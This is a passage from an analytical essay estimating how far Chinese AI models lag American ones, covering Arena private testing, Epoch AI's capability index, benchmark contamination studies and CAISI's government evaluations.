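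The paper also simulated the gain from testing several versions, but reports about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of abilities. It estimated that testing 50 versions adds about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the advantage disappears as new votes come in. LMArena also said that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, that any developer could test privately, and that its policy had been public since March 2024. It promised to mark some scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived.

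LMArena is right that the gain fades, and the simulation is weak evidence of its size. But even a gain of 11 points would be almost half of the 23-point lead of February 2025. Meta, Google and Amazon used private testing most, so the practice probably made the American lead look larger than it was. The direct evidence covers only early 2025, and the evidence for 2024 is indirect. Singh and colleagues think Google was unlikely to have regained first place so quickly in November 2024 unless it was testing several versions at once.

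Large American companies also received more of the Arena's data through votes on their models. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. LMArena replied that the paper undercounted open models and that they made up 40.9% of the total. The figures differ largely because the paper counts fully open-source models separately, at 8.9%. Including them brings its total for open models to 38.6%.

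Such data can help a developer tailor a model to voters' preferences. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model improved little on other tasks. LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses a language model as the judge, so the result doesn't show how much human votes would change. Any advantage would have gone mainly to OpenAI and Google, the two companies at the top of the board in late 2024, and would again have widened the apparent American lead.

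## Turning scores into months of lag

The American leads on MMLU, MMMU and Chatbot Arena can't be averaged because they are on different scales, and none of them shows how many months behind China was. Epoch AI combines many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and compares the dates on which each country's models reached the same score. Using this method, Epoch AI found that China has lagged by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

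The lag of a single model is much less certain than the average. DeepSeek-V3 was nine days or six months behind when it came out in December 2024, depending on how one counts.

### One scale for many tests

The ECI uses item response theory, the family of statistical models to which the Rasch formula belongs. Written compactly, that formula is

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma(\theta - \delta), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

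where *θ* is again the model's ability and *δ* is the difficulty of the task.

The blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains how the ECI applies this to whole tests instead of single tasks. Each test has a difficulty, which is the ability a model needs to score 50%, and a slope, which describes how sharply scores rise with ability. With *α* for the slope, the expected score is

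$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(\alpha(\theta - \delta)\big)$$

On a test with a difficulty of 130 and a slope of 0.1, a model with an ability of 140 should score 73%, and one with an ability of 150 should score 88%. If the slope were 0.3, the weaker model would score 95%, leaving little room for the stronger one to do better.

Epoch AI knows only the scores, so it looks for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best predict all of them. A model does not need a score on every test as long as enough tests overlap, just as two models on the Arena do not need to have been compared directly. The method also handles saturation better than a simple average does, because two models that nearly tie on an easy test such as MMLU can still have different ECI scores.

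Anthropic now uses the same method for its own index, which offers a check on the method's predictions. On Anthropic's scale, GPQA Diamond has a difficulty of just under 130. Claude 3 Opus has a slightly lower ability, so it should score a little below 50%. It scored 50.4%.

The zero of the scale is arbitrary, as it is with Arena ratings. Epoch AI sets the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150, so 20 points is the progress American developers made between those two models.

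The ECI gives each model a single score, so it can't show that DeepSeek-R1, for example, is strong in mathematics but weak on obscure English facts. Most of the tests it uses are also public, and a model that has been trained on the questions will get an ECI score that is too high.

### How Epoch AI counts the months

The calculation has five steps:

1. For each country, list every model that had the country's highest ECI score when it came out.
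2. Drop the first model on each list: Meta's LLaMA-65B and Baichuan1-7B, from the Chinese company Baichuan. The data start in January 2023, and Epoch AI thought neither model was likely to have been at the true frontier.
3. Pick a day and look up the score of the best Chinese model at that time.
4. Find the last day on which the leading American model was no better. Scores within one point of each other count as equal. The time since that day is the lag.
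5. Repeat this for every day and take the average.

If the best Chinese model scores 140, for example, an American leader with 140.8 counts as equal and one with 141.2 counts as better. The lag grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model comes out, and then it falls.

The maximum lag of 14 months dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first matched GPT-4 by Epoch AI's count. Epoch AI identifies the model as DeepSeek-V2 in a similar study of open-weight models. DeepSeek released it on 7 May 2024, almost 14 months after GPT-4. It scored 125.5 to GPT-4's 125.8, which counted as a match because the difference was within the one-point tolerance.

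Alibaba's Qwen2-72B also fell just short, with 125.3 points in June. Without the tolerance, the first Chinese model to pass GPT-4 would have been Qwen2.5-72B, with 129.3 points on 19 September, and the maximum lag would have been 18 months.

Epoch AI scores only models with results on enough public tests, so some of the strongest Chinese models of 2024 have no ECI score. They include 01.AI's Yi-Large and Yi-Lightning, the two that did best on the Arena that year, and DeepSeek-V2.5. If any of these three was better than the Chinese models that do have scores, the true lag in 2024 was shorter than the calculated one.

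### What the scores show about 2024

The table applies the one-point tolerance to the scores that Epoch AI published with its lag estimate. It leaves out Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose score has a problem described below.

| Chinese model | ECI | Best American leader it equalled | ECI | Months since that model's release | Months since a better American model replaced it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
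| DeepSeek-V2 (7 May) | 125.5 | GPT-4 | 125.8 | 13.8 | 2.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B (19 September) | 129.3 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.0 | 3.0 | 0.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (26 December) | 136.5 | o1-mini | 136.4 | 3.4 | 0.3 |

OpenAI released o1-mini on the same day as o1-preview, which scored slightly lower, at 135.3. The full o1 scored 142.3, almost six points more than V3.

The lag counted from release is how long the United States had already had a model as good as the Chinese one, while the lag counted from replacement is how long it had had a better one. The two figures differ widely for DeepSeek-V2 because GPT-4 stayed in the lead for almost a year, until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus. V2 came out 14 months after GPT-4 but only two months after Claude 3 Opus.

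Epoch AI's written rule, the fourth step above, is to count from a model's replacement, but its results look more like counts from release. DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025, 4.3 months after o1-mini, which fits the reported minimum lag of four months. Counting from o1-mini's replacement by o1 would put R1 only about one month behind.

Counting from release seems better for judging how quickly Chinese laboratories can match an American advance, because the other method makes a follower look good whenever the leader has not been improving.

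#### Scores that mix versions

The table's figure for DeepSeek-V3 is too favourable. DeepSeek released a stronger version of V3 in March 2025, and the data behind the lag estimate use the same score, 136.5, for both versions. In its September 2026 scores, Epoch AI gives the original December version 133.1 points and the March version 137.1.

With 133.1 points, V3 no longer matches o1-mini, and the best American leader it matches is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024. V3's lag on the day it was released rises from 3.4 months to 6.2 months if counted from the American model's release, and from nine days to 3.4 months if counted from the date that model was replaced as leader.

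Gemini 1.5 Pro has the opposite problem, which makes the American side look better. The older data give its May and September 2024 versions a single score of 132.3, as if Google had already reached that level in May. The newer data give the May version 127.2 and the September version 132.7. If the older score is dated to May, Qwen2.5-72B equals only GPT-4o and lags by 4.2 months. When the two versions are scored separately, it equals Claude 3.5 Sonnet and lags by 3.0 months.

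The newer scores also change which model first caught up with GPT-4. GPT-4 now has 126.2 points and DeepSeek-V2 has 124.6, a gap that exceeds the tolerance. Qwen2-72B, with 125.3, is now the first to catch up, and the maximum lag rises to almost 15 months. This change came from new test results that moved the GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V2 scores by a point or less each.

#### Errors in the scores

Each ECI score also has a margin of error. Epoch AI's 90% range for Qwen2.5-72B runs from 122.9 to 130.7. If the American scores are held fixed, the top of that range equals Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score, which gives a lag of three months. The bottom is below GPT-4's score, which gives a lag of more than 18 months. The range of lags is so wide because American scores were rising slowly at the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months after GPT-4 and scored only four points higher, so an error of a few points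 can change the estimated lag by more than a year.

For V3, the same exercise gives a much narrower range of lags. Its score could be from 128.6 to 135.6, which corresponds to a lag from release of 7.5 to 6.2 months. Even the highest score in that range is just below o1-mini's.

Holding the American scores fixed probably exaggerates the uncertainty. The same tests help set both the Chinese and American scores, so some errors push both in the same direction and cancel out in a comparison. Epoch AI's study of open-weight and closed models accounts for this by drawing many random samples from its test results, with repeats allowed. For each sample, it recalculates every ECI score and compares the two models. It counts an open-weight model as having caught up if it beats the closed one in at least 5% of samples.

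That rule counts uncertainty in the follower's favor, so noisier data make the lag look shorter. The rule put the best open-weight models four months behind from January to May 2026. When Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the lag was six months.

### Looking back and looking ahead

Each of these lags is the age of the American model that today's best Chinese model equals. One can also estimate how long China will take to equal today's best American model. As scaling01 points out, that requires a forecast, because the Chinese model does not exist yet.

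The two lags can differ. If the leader is *G* points ahead, and the leader and follower improve at rates of *v*<sub>L</sub> and *v*<sub>F</sub> points a year, then

$$\text{backward lag} = \frac{G}{v_L}, \qquad \text{forward lag} = \frac{G}{v_F}$$

Suppose the gap is 7 points, the leader gains 14 points a year and the follower gains 10. The follower is six months behind in the sense that the leader had the follower's present score six months ago, but the follower will need more than eight months to reach the leader's present score.

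In a July 2026 post, scaling01 made such a forecast for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had offered to selected organisations in April. The model's estimated ECI was 161, and the extended trend in Chinese scores reaches that level in March 2027, a forward lag of 11 months, with a range of about nine to 14. The backward estimate from trend lines in the same post was six months. The forecast depends on Chinese scores continuing to rise in a straight line and on the score for Mythos Preview, which had to be estimated because Anthropic had published results only on its own version of the index.

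Chinese models have already equalled the older American models, so those need no forecast. The table uses Epoch AI's September 2026 scores and the one-point tolerance. Each American model in the table held the record when it came out.

| American model | Release | First Chinese model to equal it | Release | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | Qwen2-72B | 7 June 2024 | 14.8 |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | Qwen2.5-72B | 19 September 2024 | 4.2 |
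| o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 4.3 |
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, updated version | 28 May 2025 | 5.3 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 6.7 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | Qwen 3.6 Plus | 31 March 2026 | 7.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | Qwen3.7-Max | 19 May 2026 | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 5.3 |

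Chinese laboratories took almost 15 months to equal GPT-4, but they have equalled later American record-holders in three to eight months. The three-month case, not in the table, is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Qwen2.5-72B equalled in September 2024. The seven-month average since 2023 therefore includes a long early lag that has not recurred, at least among the models that China has equalled so far.

In early 2024, China still had no model that matched one OpenAI had released in March 2023. By autumn, its best models were only three or four months behind the best ordinary chat models. The narrowing gaps on MMLU and the Arena reflected a real reduction in the lag, even though o1 then put American models further ahead in points.

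After 2024 the lag grew again, from about four months for GPT-4o and o1-mini to almost eight for GPT-5, then fell to a little over five for GPT-5.3 Codex. Given the errors in the scores, these changes are too small to show a lasting trend.

### The lag in 2026

American progress sped up over the same period. From GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, the record among models without reasoning training rose by 6 ECI points a year. Since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, the overall record has risen by 14 points a year. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI also found that progress had nearly doubled in speed, but dated the change to April 2024, before o1-preview came out. The scores from that period are too uncertain to show which month is right, because GPT-4o's score in that analysis has a range of almost 13 points.

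Faster progress makes the lag easier to measure. The one-point tolerance equals two months of progress at 6 points a year, but less than four weeks at 14 points a year.

It also explains how a steady lag can go with a growing gap in points. If China follows the same path seven months later, the gap in points is simply the amount of American progress in seven months:

$$G = v_L \times \frac{7}{12}$$

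A seven-month lag equals a gap of 3.5 points when scores rise by 6 points a year, and 8.2 points when they rise by 14. If progress sped up that much, someone comparing scores on the same day would see the American lead more than double, even though Chinese laboratories took no longer than before to reach each level.

Epoch AI found a similar gap in its study of open-weight models. From January to May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average 8 points behind the best closed ones, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. This is a good proxy for the gap between the countries, because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the strongest American ones are closed. At 14 points a year, gaining 8 points takes almost seven months, which is closer to the six-month lag under Epoch AI's strict rule than to the four-month lag under its lenient one.

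Open-weight models are a weaker stand-in for Chinese models in 2024, when one of the best was Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Epoch AI estimates that it was level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet until o1-mini came out. That helps explain why open-weight models were only about three and a half months behind on average from 2023 to October 2025, half the average Chinese lag.

#### Kimi K3

Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced on 16 July 2026, was the best Chinese result of the summer. Some observers thought it had reached the frontier. In Moonshot's own comparison on 35 tests, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. The three American models were then between one and seven weeks old.

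But 24 of the 35 tests measured vision or work as an agent, in which the model uses tools and takes a series of actions. None covered long documents, and scaling01 thought none was a serious test of mathematics. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 was behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old.

The choice of index matters just as much. scaling01 put K3 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the ECI, using the same method. The first index gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short programming problems and is closer to a measure of everyday usefulness, while the ECI is closer to a measure of general ability. K3 may well have been nearer the frontier for programmers than for mathematicians.

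Epoch AI had not yet published an ECI score for K3, so scaling01 calculated a provisional one of 155.5. Epoch AI later published a score of 157.3, with a range of 154.7 to 159.7. The lag is the same with either score because K3 matches GPT-5.3 Codex, released 5.3 months earlier, but not GPT-5.4 Pro, which replaced it 4.4 months before K3 came out.

K3 also narrowed the gap in points. The day before its release, the best Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, was 8.9 points behind Claude Fable 5. K3 was 5.2 points behind. No other Chinese model had overtaken K3 by mid-August, although Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max came within a point.

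#### The lag in late 2026

In mid-August, Claude Fable 5 still held the record with 162.5 points. Epoch AI projects that the American trend since September 2024 will reach about 168 points in mid-November 2026, with a 90% range of roughly 164 to 174. A leader with 168 points would be almost 11 points ahead of Kimi K3, about twice the gap in July.

If no Chinese model had improved on K3 by early December, the lag would be ten months, counted from the release of GPT-5.3 Codex. That is an upper limit, because any stronger Chinese release after mid-August would shorten it. A Chinese model that matched April's GPT-5.5 Pro, at about 161 points, would bring the lag back to a little over seven months.

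Even a correctly calculated lag on the ECI may understate the real gap. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests, possibly because open-weight developers work harder to raise public scores.

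## Results on private and newly written tests

Nearly all the scores so far come from public tests, and a developer can raise a model's score on a public test without making the model better. It is much harder to prepare a model for questions that are secret or were written after its training ended. If public tests overstated how good Chinese models were relative to Western ones, the Chinese models' scores should fall more on questions that are new to them.

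In many comparisons, Chinese models lost ground on private and newly written tests. Some Western models did too, and the evidence is far better for 2025 and 2026 than for 2024.

### How a score can rise without ability

The simplest cause is contamination, which can happen without bad intent. Developers train models on huge collections of web pages, and copies of popular tests are on the web, often with worked solutions. Developers usually remove pages that share long runs of words with a known test, but this can miss reworded questions.

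Suppose a model can solve a share *a* of the problems of some kind, and has also memorised the answers to a share *m* of the test. Its expected score is

$$\text{score} = m + (1-m)\,a$$

On a new test of equal difficulty it scores only *a*, so the fall is

$$\text{fall} = m\,(1-a)$$

A small fall in score on new questions doesn't prove that the training data were free of test questions, especially for a strong model on an easy test. A model that can solve 40% of the problems and has memorised a tenth of the test scores 46%, then falls six points on new questions. For a model that can solve 95%, the same memorisation adds only half a point, because it would have answered most of the memorised questions correctly anyway.

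Tuning towards a test is harder to detect. Without any leaked questions, a developer can produce thousands of practice problems in the style of the test, or train several versions of a model and keep the one that scores best. New questions in the same style reveal only part of this tuning, because the practice helps with them too, so a test of an unfamiliar kind reveals more.

In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues use economic models of incentives to make the case for keeping test questions secret. In most of these models, people have less reason to game a measure when they don't know exactly what will be rewarded. A developer facing hidden questions has to spread its effort more widely, which is closer to improving its language model in general.

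### Newly written arithmetic problems

The best-known check of this kind from 2024 is GSM1k, which the data company Scale AI built to closely resemble the public word-problem test GSM8K. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) report that each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote a new one that took a given number of steps, without help from a language model. A second person solved the new problem without seeing the answer, and Scale AI dropped it if the two answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,205 remained after this and later checks, one of which matched the size of the answers to those in GSM8K.

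The comparison works only if GSM8K and the newly written GSM1k are equally hard. People who saw four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k picked out the new one 22% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.07 problems from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k, so the new set was, if anything, slightly easier. Two models trained before GSM8K existed did about equally well on both.

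The table gives the scores of some of the models. The last column gives the change in each score when the researchers used a prompt with different worked examples and a different answer format. The changes are calculated from unrounded scores.

| Model | Country | GSM8K | GSM1k | Change | Change, other prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | China | 43.7 | 35.7 | −8.0 | −5.8 |
| Phi-2 (Microsoft) | US | 56.6 | 50.4 | −6.3 | −3.4 |
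| Llama 3 8B Instruct | US | 75.2 | 69.0 | −6.2 | −2.3 |
| Yi-34B-Chat | China | 68.5 | 65.0 | −3.5 | −2.2 |
| Mistral Medium | France | 79.0 | 75.5 | −3.5 | −1.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (April) | US | 89.7 | 89.2 | −0.5 | −3.5 |
| GPT-4o | US | 93.1 | 92.9 | −0.2 | +1.2 |
| Mistral Large | France | 85.3 | 85.4 | +0.1 | +1.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | US | 80.2 | 82.4 | +2.2 | +0.6 |
| DeepSeekMath 7B RL | China | 18.7 | 21.7 | +3.1 | −6.4 |

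The score of 01.AI's small Yi model fell more than any other, but most of the models with the next-largest drops were Western. Scores fell most consistently across sizes and versions for Microsoft's Phi and the Mistral family. For Yi-34B-Chat, chance alone would produce a difference of 3.5 points or more about 6% of the time.

The DeepSeek model's results depended heavily on the prompt. With the standard prompt it scored 18.7% on GSM8K, probably because the marking program rejected the form of its answers, and it seemed to do better on the new problems. With the other prompt it scored 76.0% on GSM8K and 6.4 points lower on the new problems, the second-largest drop of any model.

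To test for memorisation, Zhang and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the text of the GSM8K questions, averaged per character. Models that assigned the text a higher probability also tended to have larger drops in score, with a modest rank correlation of 0.36. Some models did not fit this pattern. The Llemma models' scores hardly fell, although their training data contained a few GSM8K problems. Math-Shepherd, a version of Mistral's 7B model trained further for mathematics, fell 7.2 points although it assigned the GSM8K text a relatively low probability. Zhang and colleagues suspect that developers had also collected training data resembling the test, or chosen between versions of a model by their GSM8K scores.

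The leading American models' scores did not fall on the new test, but the formula above shows that this is weak evidence about their training data. Memorising about 12% of the old test would explain Yi-6B-Chat's drop of eight points. The same 12% would have caused a drop of only 0.9 points for GPT-4o, roughly the size of a typical chance error in the comparison. Zhang and colleagues lean towards a similar explanation, that strong models can solve new grade-school problems whether or not they have seen the old ones. If careful handling of training data were the reason instead, Mistral would have had to take special care with its largest model and no other.

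The main limitation of GSM1k for comparing Chinese and Western models in 2024 is that none of the Chinese models it tested was near the frontier. It did not test Yi-Large, DeepSeek-V2 or any Qwen model.

### Programming problems with dates

*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) gets new questions without hiring anyone to write them, by taking them from the regular programming contests on LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces. The researchers collected 511 problems from May 2023 to May 2024. Since every problem has a publication date, they compared each model's results on problems from before and after its training data ended.

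DeepSeek's 33-billion-parameter programming model did much worse on LeetCode problems published after August 2023, shortly before its release, than on earlier ones. The version without post-training scored about 60% on problems from May and about zero on those from September. With only about 18 problems a month, each monthly score is imprecise, but chance is unlikely to explain a drop that large.

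Western models showed the same pattern. GPT-4o did worse on LeetCode problems published from November 2023 onward, when its training data ended. Mistral's Codestral scored 36.5% on problems published up to January 2024 and 28.3% on later ones. In an earlier test that Truong, Wang and colleagues cite, GPT-4 solved all ten old Codeforces problems and none of the ten recent ones.

Scores for GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Pro, Mistral Large and the Claude 3 models did not change sharply over the period, and the scores that did drop did so at different dates. If later problems had simply been harder, all the models' scores should have dropped together. The drops also appeared mainly on LeetCode problems, while scores on AtCoder problems stayed fairly steady, which suggests that some developers' training data included LeetCode problems.

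HumanEval matters more for comparing the countries because it was one of the four public tests on which China seemed to have caught up. On HumanEval+, a version that checks the programs more thoroughly, DeepSeek's 33B model trailed GPT-4 Turbo by 4.3 points. On contest problems published since September 2023, it trailed by 16.2 points.

A smaller DeepSeek model and Alibaba's CodeQwen both beat Claude 3 Sonnet on HumanEval+, but finished more than 20 points behind it on the easiest of the new problems. Harder questions don't explain this reversal, because they can widen a gap in points even when the gap in ability stays the same, but they don't change which of two models is ahead. Jain and colleagues found that the models that did well on HumanEval+ but much worse on the new problems were mostly open-weight ones with extra training on examples, while closed models did about equally well on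 both tests. They suspect that the examples were too similar to HumanEval's short, isolated exercises.

These DeepSeek models date from 2023, so the result does not show how V3 or Qwen2.5 would have done. The HumanEval gap reported for the end of 2024 was 3.7 points, and the result shows that models about that close on HumanEval can be much further apart on other tests.

### What Qwen2.5 remembered

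Wu, Zhang and colleagues at Fudan University later found that Alibaba's Qwen2.5 had memorised part of MATH-500, a selection of 500 problems from the MATH test (*Reasoning or Memorization?*, 2025). They gave models the first 60% of the text of each question and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version specialised in mathematics, reproduced the rest of the question word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The Qwen model also correctly answered 53.6% of these unfinished questions, and Llama 2.4%.

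A model that is good at mathematics might predict how a problem continues without having seen it, so the researchers repeated the trial with problems from May 2025, after Qwen2.5's release. Neither model reproduced any of them. The Qwen model exactly completed six of the 30 questions from the 2024 AIME exam and none from the 2025 exam. The ordinary Qwen2.5-7B had memorized less than the mathematics version, but it still completed 21.2% of the MATH-500 questions.

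This memorization also explained why other researchers had been able to raise Qwen2.5's MATH-500 score, but not Llama's, through reinforcement learning with random rewards, which on average favored right answers no more than wrong ones. Wu and colleagues reproduced the effect with the same group-comparison method that DeepSeek used for R1.

Their explanation is the limit that this method puts on each update, here 20% in either direction. If the model gives a token a probability of 0.50, training may move it only between 0.40 and 0.60, and random rewards push it up as often as down. If the probability is 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so the token can freely become more likely, but the lower limit still prevents a large decrease. Tokens in a memorised answer already have high probabilities, so random rewards make them even more likely.

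To check this, the researchers randomly generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. On these problems, correct rewards steadily improved the Qwen model, but random rewards gave no reliable gain.

In the same experiment, the Qwen model trained with correct rewards learned to do better on the random arithmetic than the best of 16 attempts before training, while Llama 3.1 8B did not. Wu and colleagues conclude that Qwen2.5 was both contaminated and better at mathematics than Llama. Their study shows that the model had seen the questions, but it does not measure how many points this added to its score. It also does not include the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 or any closed American model. Still, two of the four tests behind the claim that China had nearly caught up by the end of 2024, MATH and HumanEval, were ones that Chinese developers' models had memorised or handled unusually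 well.

### The same exam a year later

A new AIME appears every February, so the 2025 exam can be used to check models released in 2024, including DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and o1. People found the 2024 and 2025 exams about equally hard, and did slightly better in 2025. The table gives selected scores from Artificial Analysis.

| Model | Country | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | China | 39.2 | 26.0 |
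| GPT-4o (November 2024) | US | 15.0 | 6.0 |
| o1 | US | 74.4 | 71.5 |
| MiniMax-M1 | China | 84.7 | 61.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | China | 89.3 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | China | 84.0 | 82.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | US | 88.7 | 87.7 |
| Grok 4 | US | 94.3 | 92.7 |

The seven Chinese models in the comparison lost an average of 21% of their 2024 scores, while the 12 Western models lost 10%. If the groups did not really differ, a gap this large would occur by chance about 9% of the time (*p* = 0.09), so the result is suggestive but not conclusive.

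The losses are awkward to compare as percentages. GPT-4o's nine-point drop was 60% of its score, while Grok 4 had little room to show any kind of loss. Measured in odds, which allow for both problems, the Chinese models' scores fell by about half on average and the Western models' by a little over a quarter.

Two other groups have tested models on both exams, and their results weaken the case. In the results from GAIR, a Chinese research group, the Chinese models lost 19.4% and the Western ones 15.6%. In those from the testing firm Vals AI, the losses were almost the same, at 11.2% and 10.8%. Both sets include many weaker models, so they are weaker evidence about the frontier. Questions very similar to some of those on the 2025 exam were also online beforehand, and the models from mid-2025 may have trained on the exam itself. Either problem would make the losses look too small.

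For 2024, comparing individual models is more useful than comparing averages. V3 scored a third lower on the new questions, which neither it nor GPT-4o could have seen, than on the older exam. It still beat GPT-4o by 20 points, and its lead grew when measured in odds, so its advantage in mathematics over ordinary American chat models was real. But it also fell further behind o1, from 35 points to 45, so the older exam had made V3 look closer to the American frontier than it was.

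### Seventeen tests, public and private

The widest comparison, from 2026, covers open-weight and closed models on 17 tests, nine public and eight private. It relies mostly on data that Epoch AI collected. It divides each test's scores into levels, usually five points apart, and measures the time between the first closed model reaching a level and the first open-weight model reaching it. For example, R1 crossed several levels that o1-preview had crossed first, and each counted as a gap of 4.3 months. The result is based on about 110 such measurements.

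In 2026, open-weight models trailed closed ones by roughly four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. On both kinds of test, the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since. The results since July 2024, when Meta released Llama 3.1, are nearly the same if only Chinese open-weight models are counted. Before then, the gap was notably larger for Chinese models alone.

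The gap on private tests was also at its smallest at the end of 2024, when Chinese and Western models had nearly equal scores on public tests. If those public scores had come mainly from leaked questions, the private tests should still have shown a large gap. Public tests did make the gap look smaller than it was, but it was shrinking.

The 110 measurements are weaker evidence than 110 independent ones would be, because several often come from the same pair of models. Developers reported many of the 2023 and 2024 scores themselves. A language model, Claude Opus 4.7, first selected which measurements to include, and people overruled it in several cases. The private tests also cover different skills from the public ones. All three tests classed as reasoning were private, so part of the difference between public and private results may come from the kind of task.

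METR, an American organisation, runs one of the private tests. It measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR put DeepSeek-R1 at 31 minutes and Claude Opus 4 at 80. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025, reached just under an hour, about the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February of that year. It therefore lagged by more than eight months, slightly longer than its 6.7-month lag on Epoch AI's index.

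### CAISI's evaluations

The most detailed tests of Chinese models come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government's standards agency, NIST. CAISI published its first evaluation on 30 September 2025, comparing three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 public and private tests. The best American model beat DeepSeek's V3.1 on almost all of them. The gap was largest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks.

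In December 2025 CAISI added Kimi K2 Thinking, then the strongest Chinese model it had tested. Some of the results, in per cent:

| Test | GPT-5 | Kimi K2 Thinking | DeepSeek V3.1 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 89.8 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 87.5 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 93.1 | 86.2 | 75.0 |
| GPQA (science) | 86.9 | 83.8 | 79.3 | 72.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 63.0 | 56.2 | 54.8 | 25.4 |
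| CVE-Bench (cybersecurity) | 65.6 | 50.5 | 36.7 | 26.7 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 73.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 16.7 |

Kimi K2 Thinking matched GPT-5 in general knowledge and did slightly better on one of two mathematics tests. On software and cybersecurity tasks, where a model works as an agent over many steps, it did worse than Claude Opus 4, which was more than five months older.

The R1 column shows that the gap between GPT-5 and R1 depends heavily on the test. GPT-5's odds of success were 1.3 times R1's on MMLU-Pro and 14 times R1's on Cybench. R1 came out almost seven months before GPT-5, so these ratios don't measure the gap between countries. But anyone relying on MMLU-Pro would have missed most of the progress made in those months.

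#### DeepSeek V4 Pro

The clearest contrast between a developer's tests and an outsider's came in May 2026. In DeepSeek's own tests, its new V4 Pro performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI (2026) found it similar to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

| Test | Questions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
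| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | semi-private | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| PortBench (software) | private | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cybersecurity) | public | 71 | 46 | 32 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | public | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | public | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| FrontierScience (science) | public | 79 | 72 | 74 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | public | 100 | 92 | 97 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | public | 96 | 95 | 96 |
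| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | public | 99 | 94 | 96 |

In PortBench, which CAISI built, a model has to rewrite a command-line program in another programming language, and hidden checks measure how much of the new version works. ARC-AGI-2 consists of grid puzzles whose rule the model has to infer from a few examples. Its questions are semi-private because a few outside parties may have seen them. CAISI used part of CTF-Archive, a set of hacking exercises, to estimate V4 Pro's score on the whole set.

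Claude Opus 4.6's odds of success were 1.8 to 2.0 times V4 Pro's on PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 and CTF-Archive. The ratio was 1.3 on SWE-bench Verified and 1.1 on GPQA Diamond, and V4 Pro was ahead in mathematics. Scores near 100% can't explain this pattern, because comparing odds corrects for the limited room they leave for a gap in percentage points.

Secrecy alone cannot explain the three weak results either, since CTF-Archive is public. DeepSeek's own report did not include any of the three tests. Developers tend to report tests on which their models do well, and may have trained with those tests in mind.

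Epoch AI's index, which uses mostly public tests that Epoch AI chooses itself, puts the Chinese lag behind GPT-5 at 7.8 months, almost the same as CAISI's eight. This suggests that the difference between two months and eight comes more from DeepSeek's choice of tests than from the use of public questions. The 17-test comparison fits this explanation less well, because its public tests gave a lag of only four to six months, but it treats tests with high scores very differently from Epoch AI's index.

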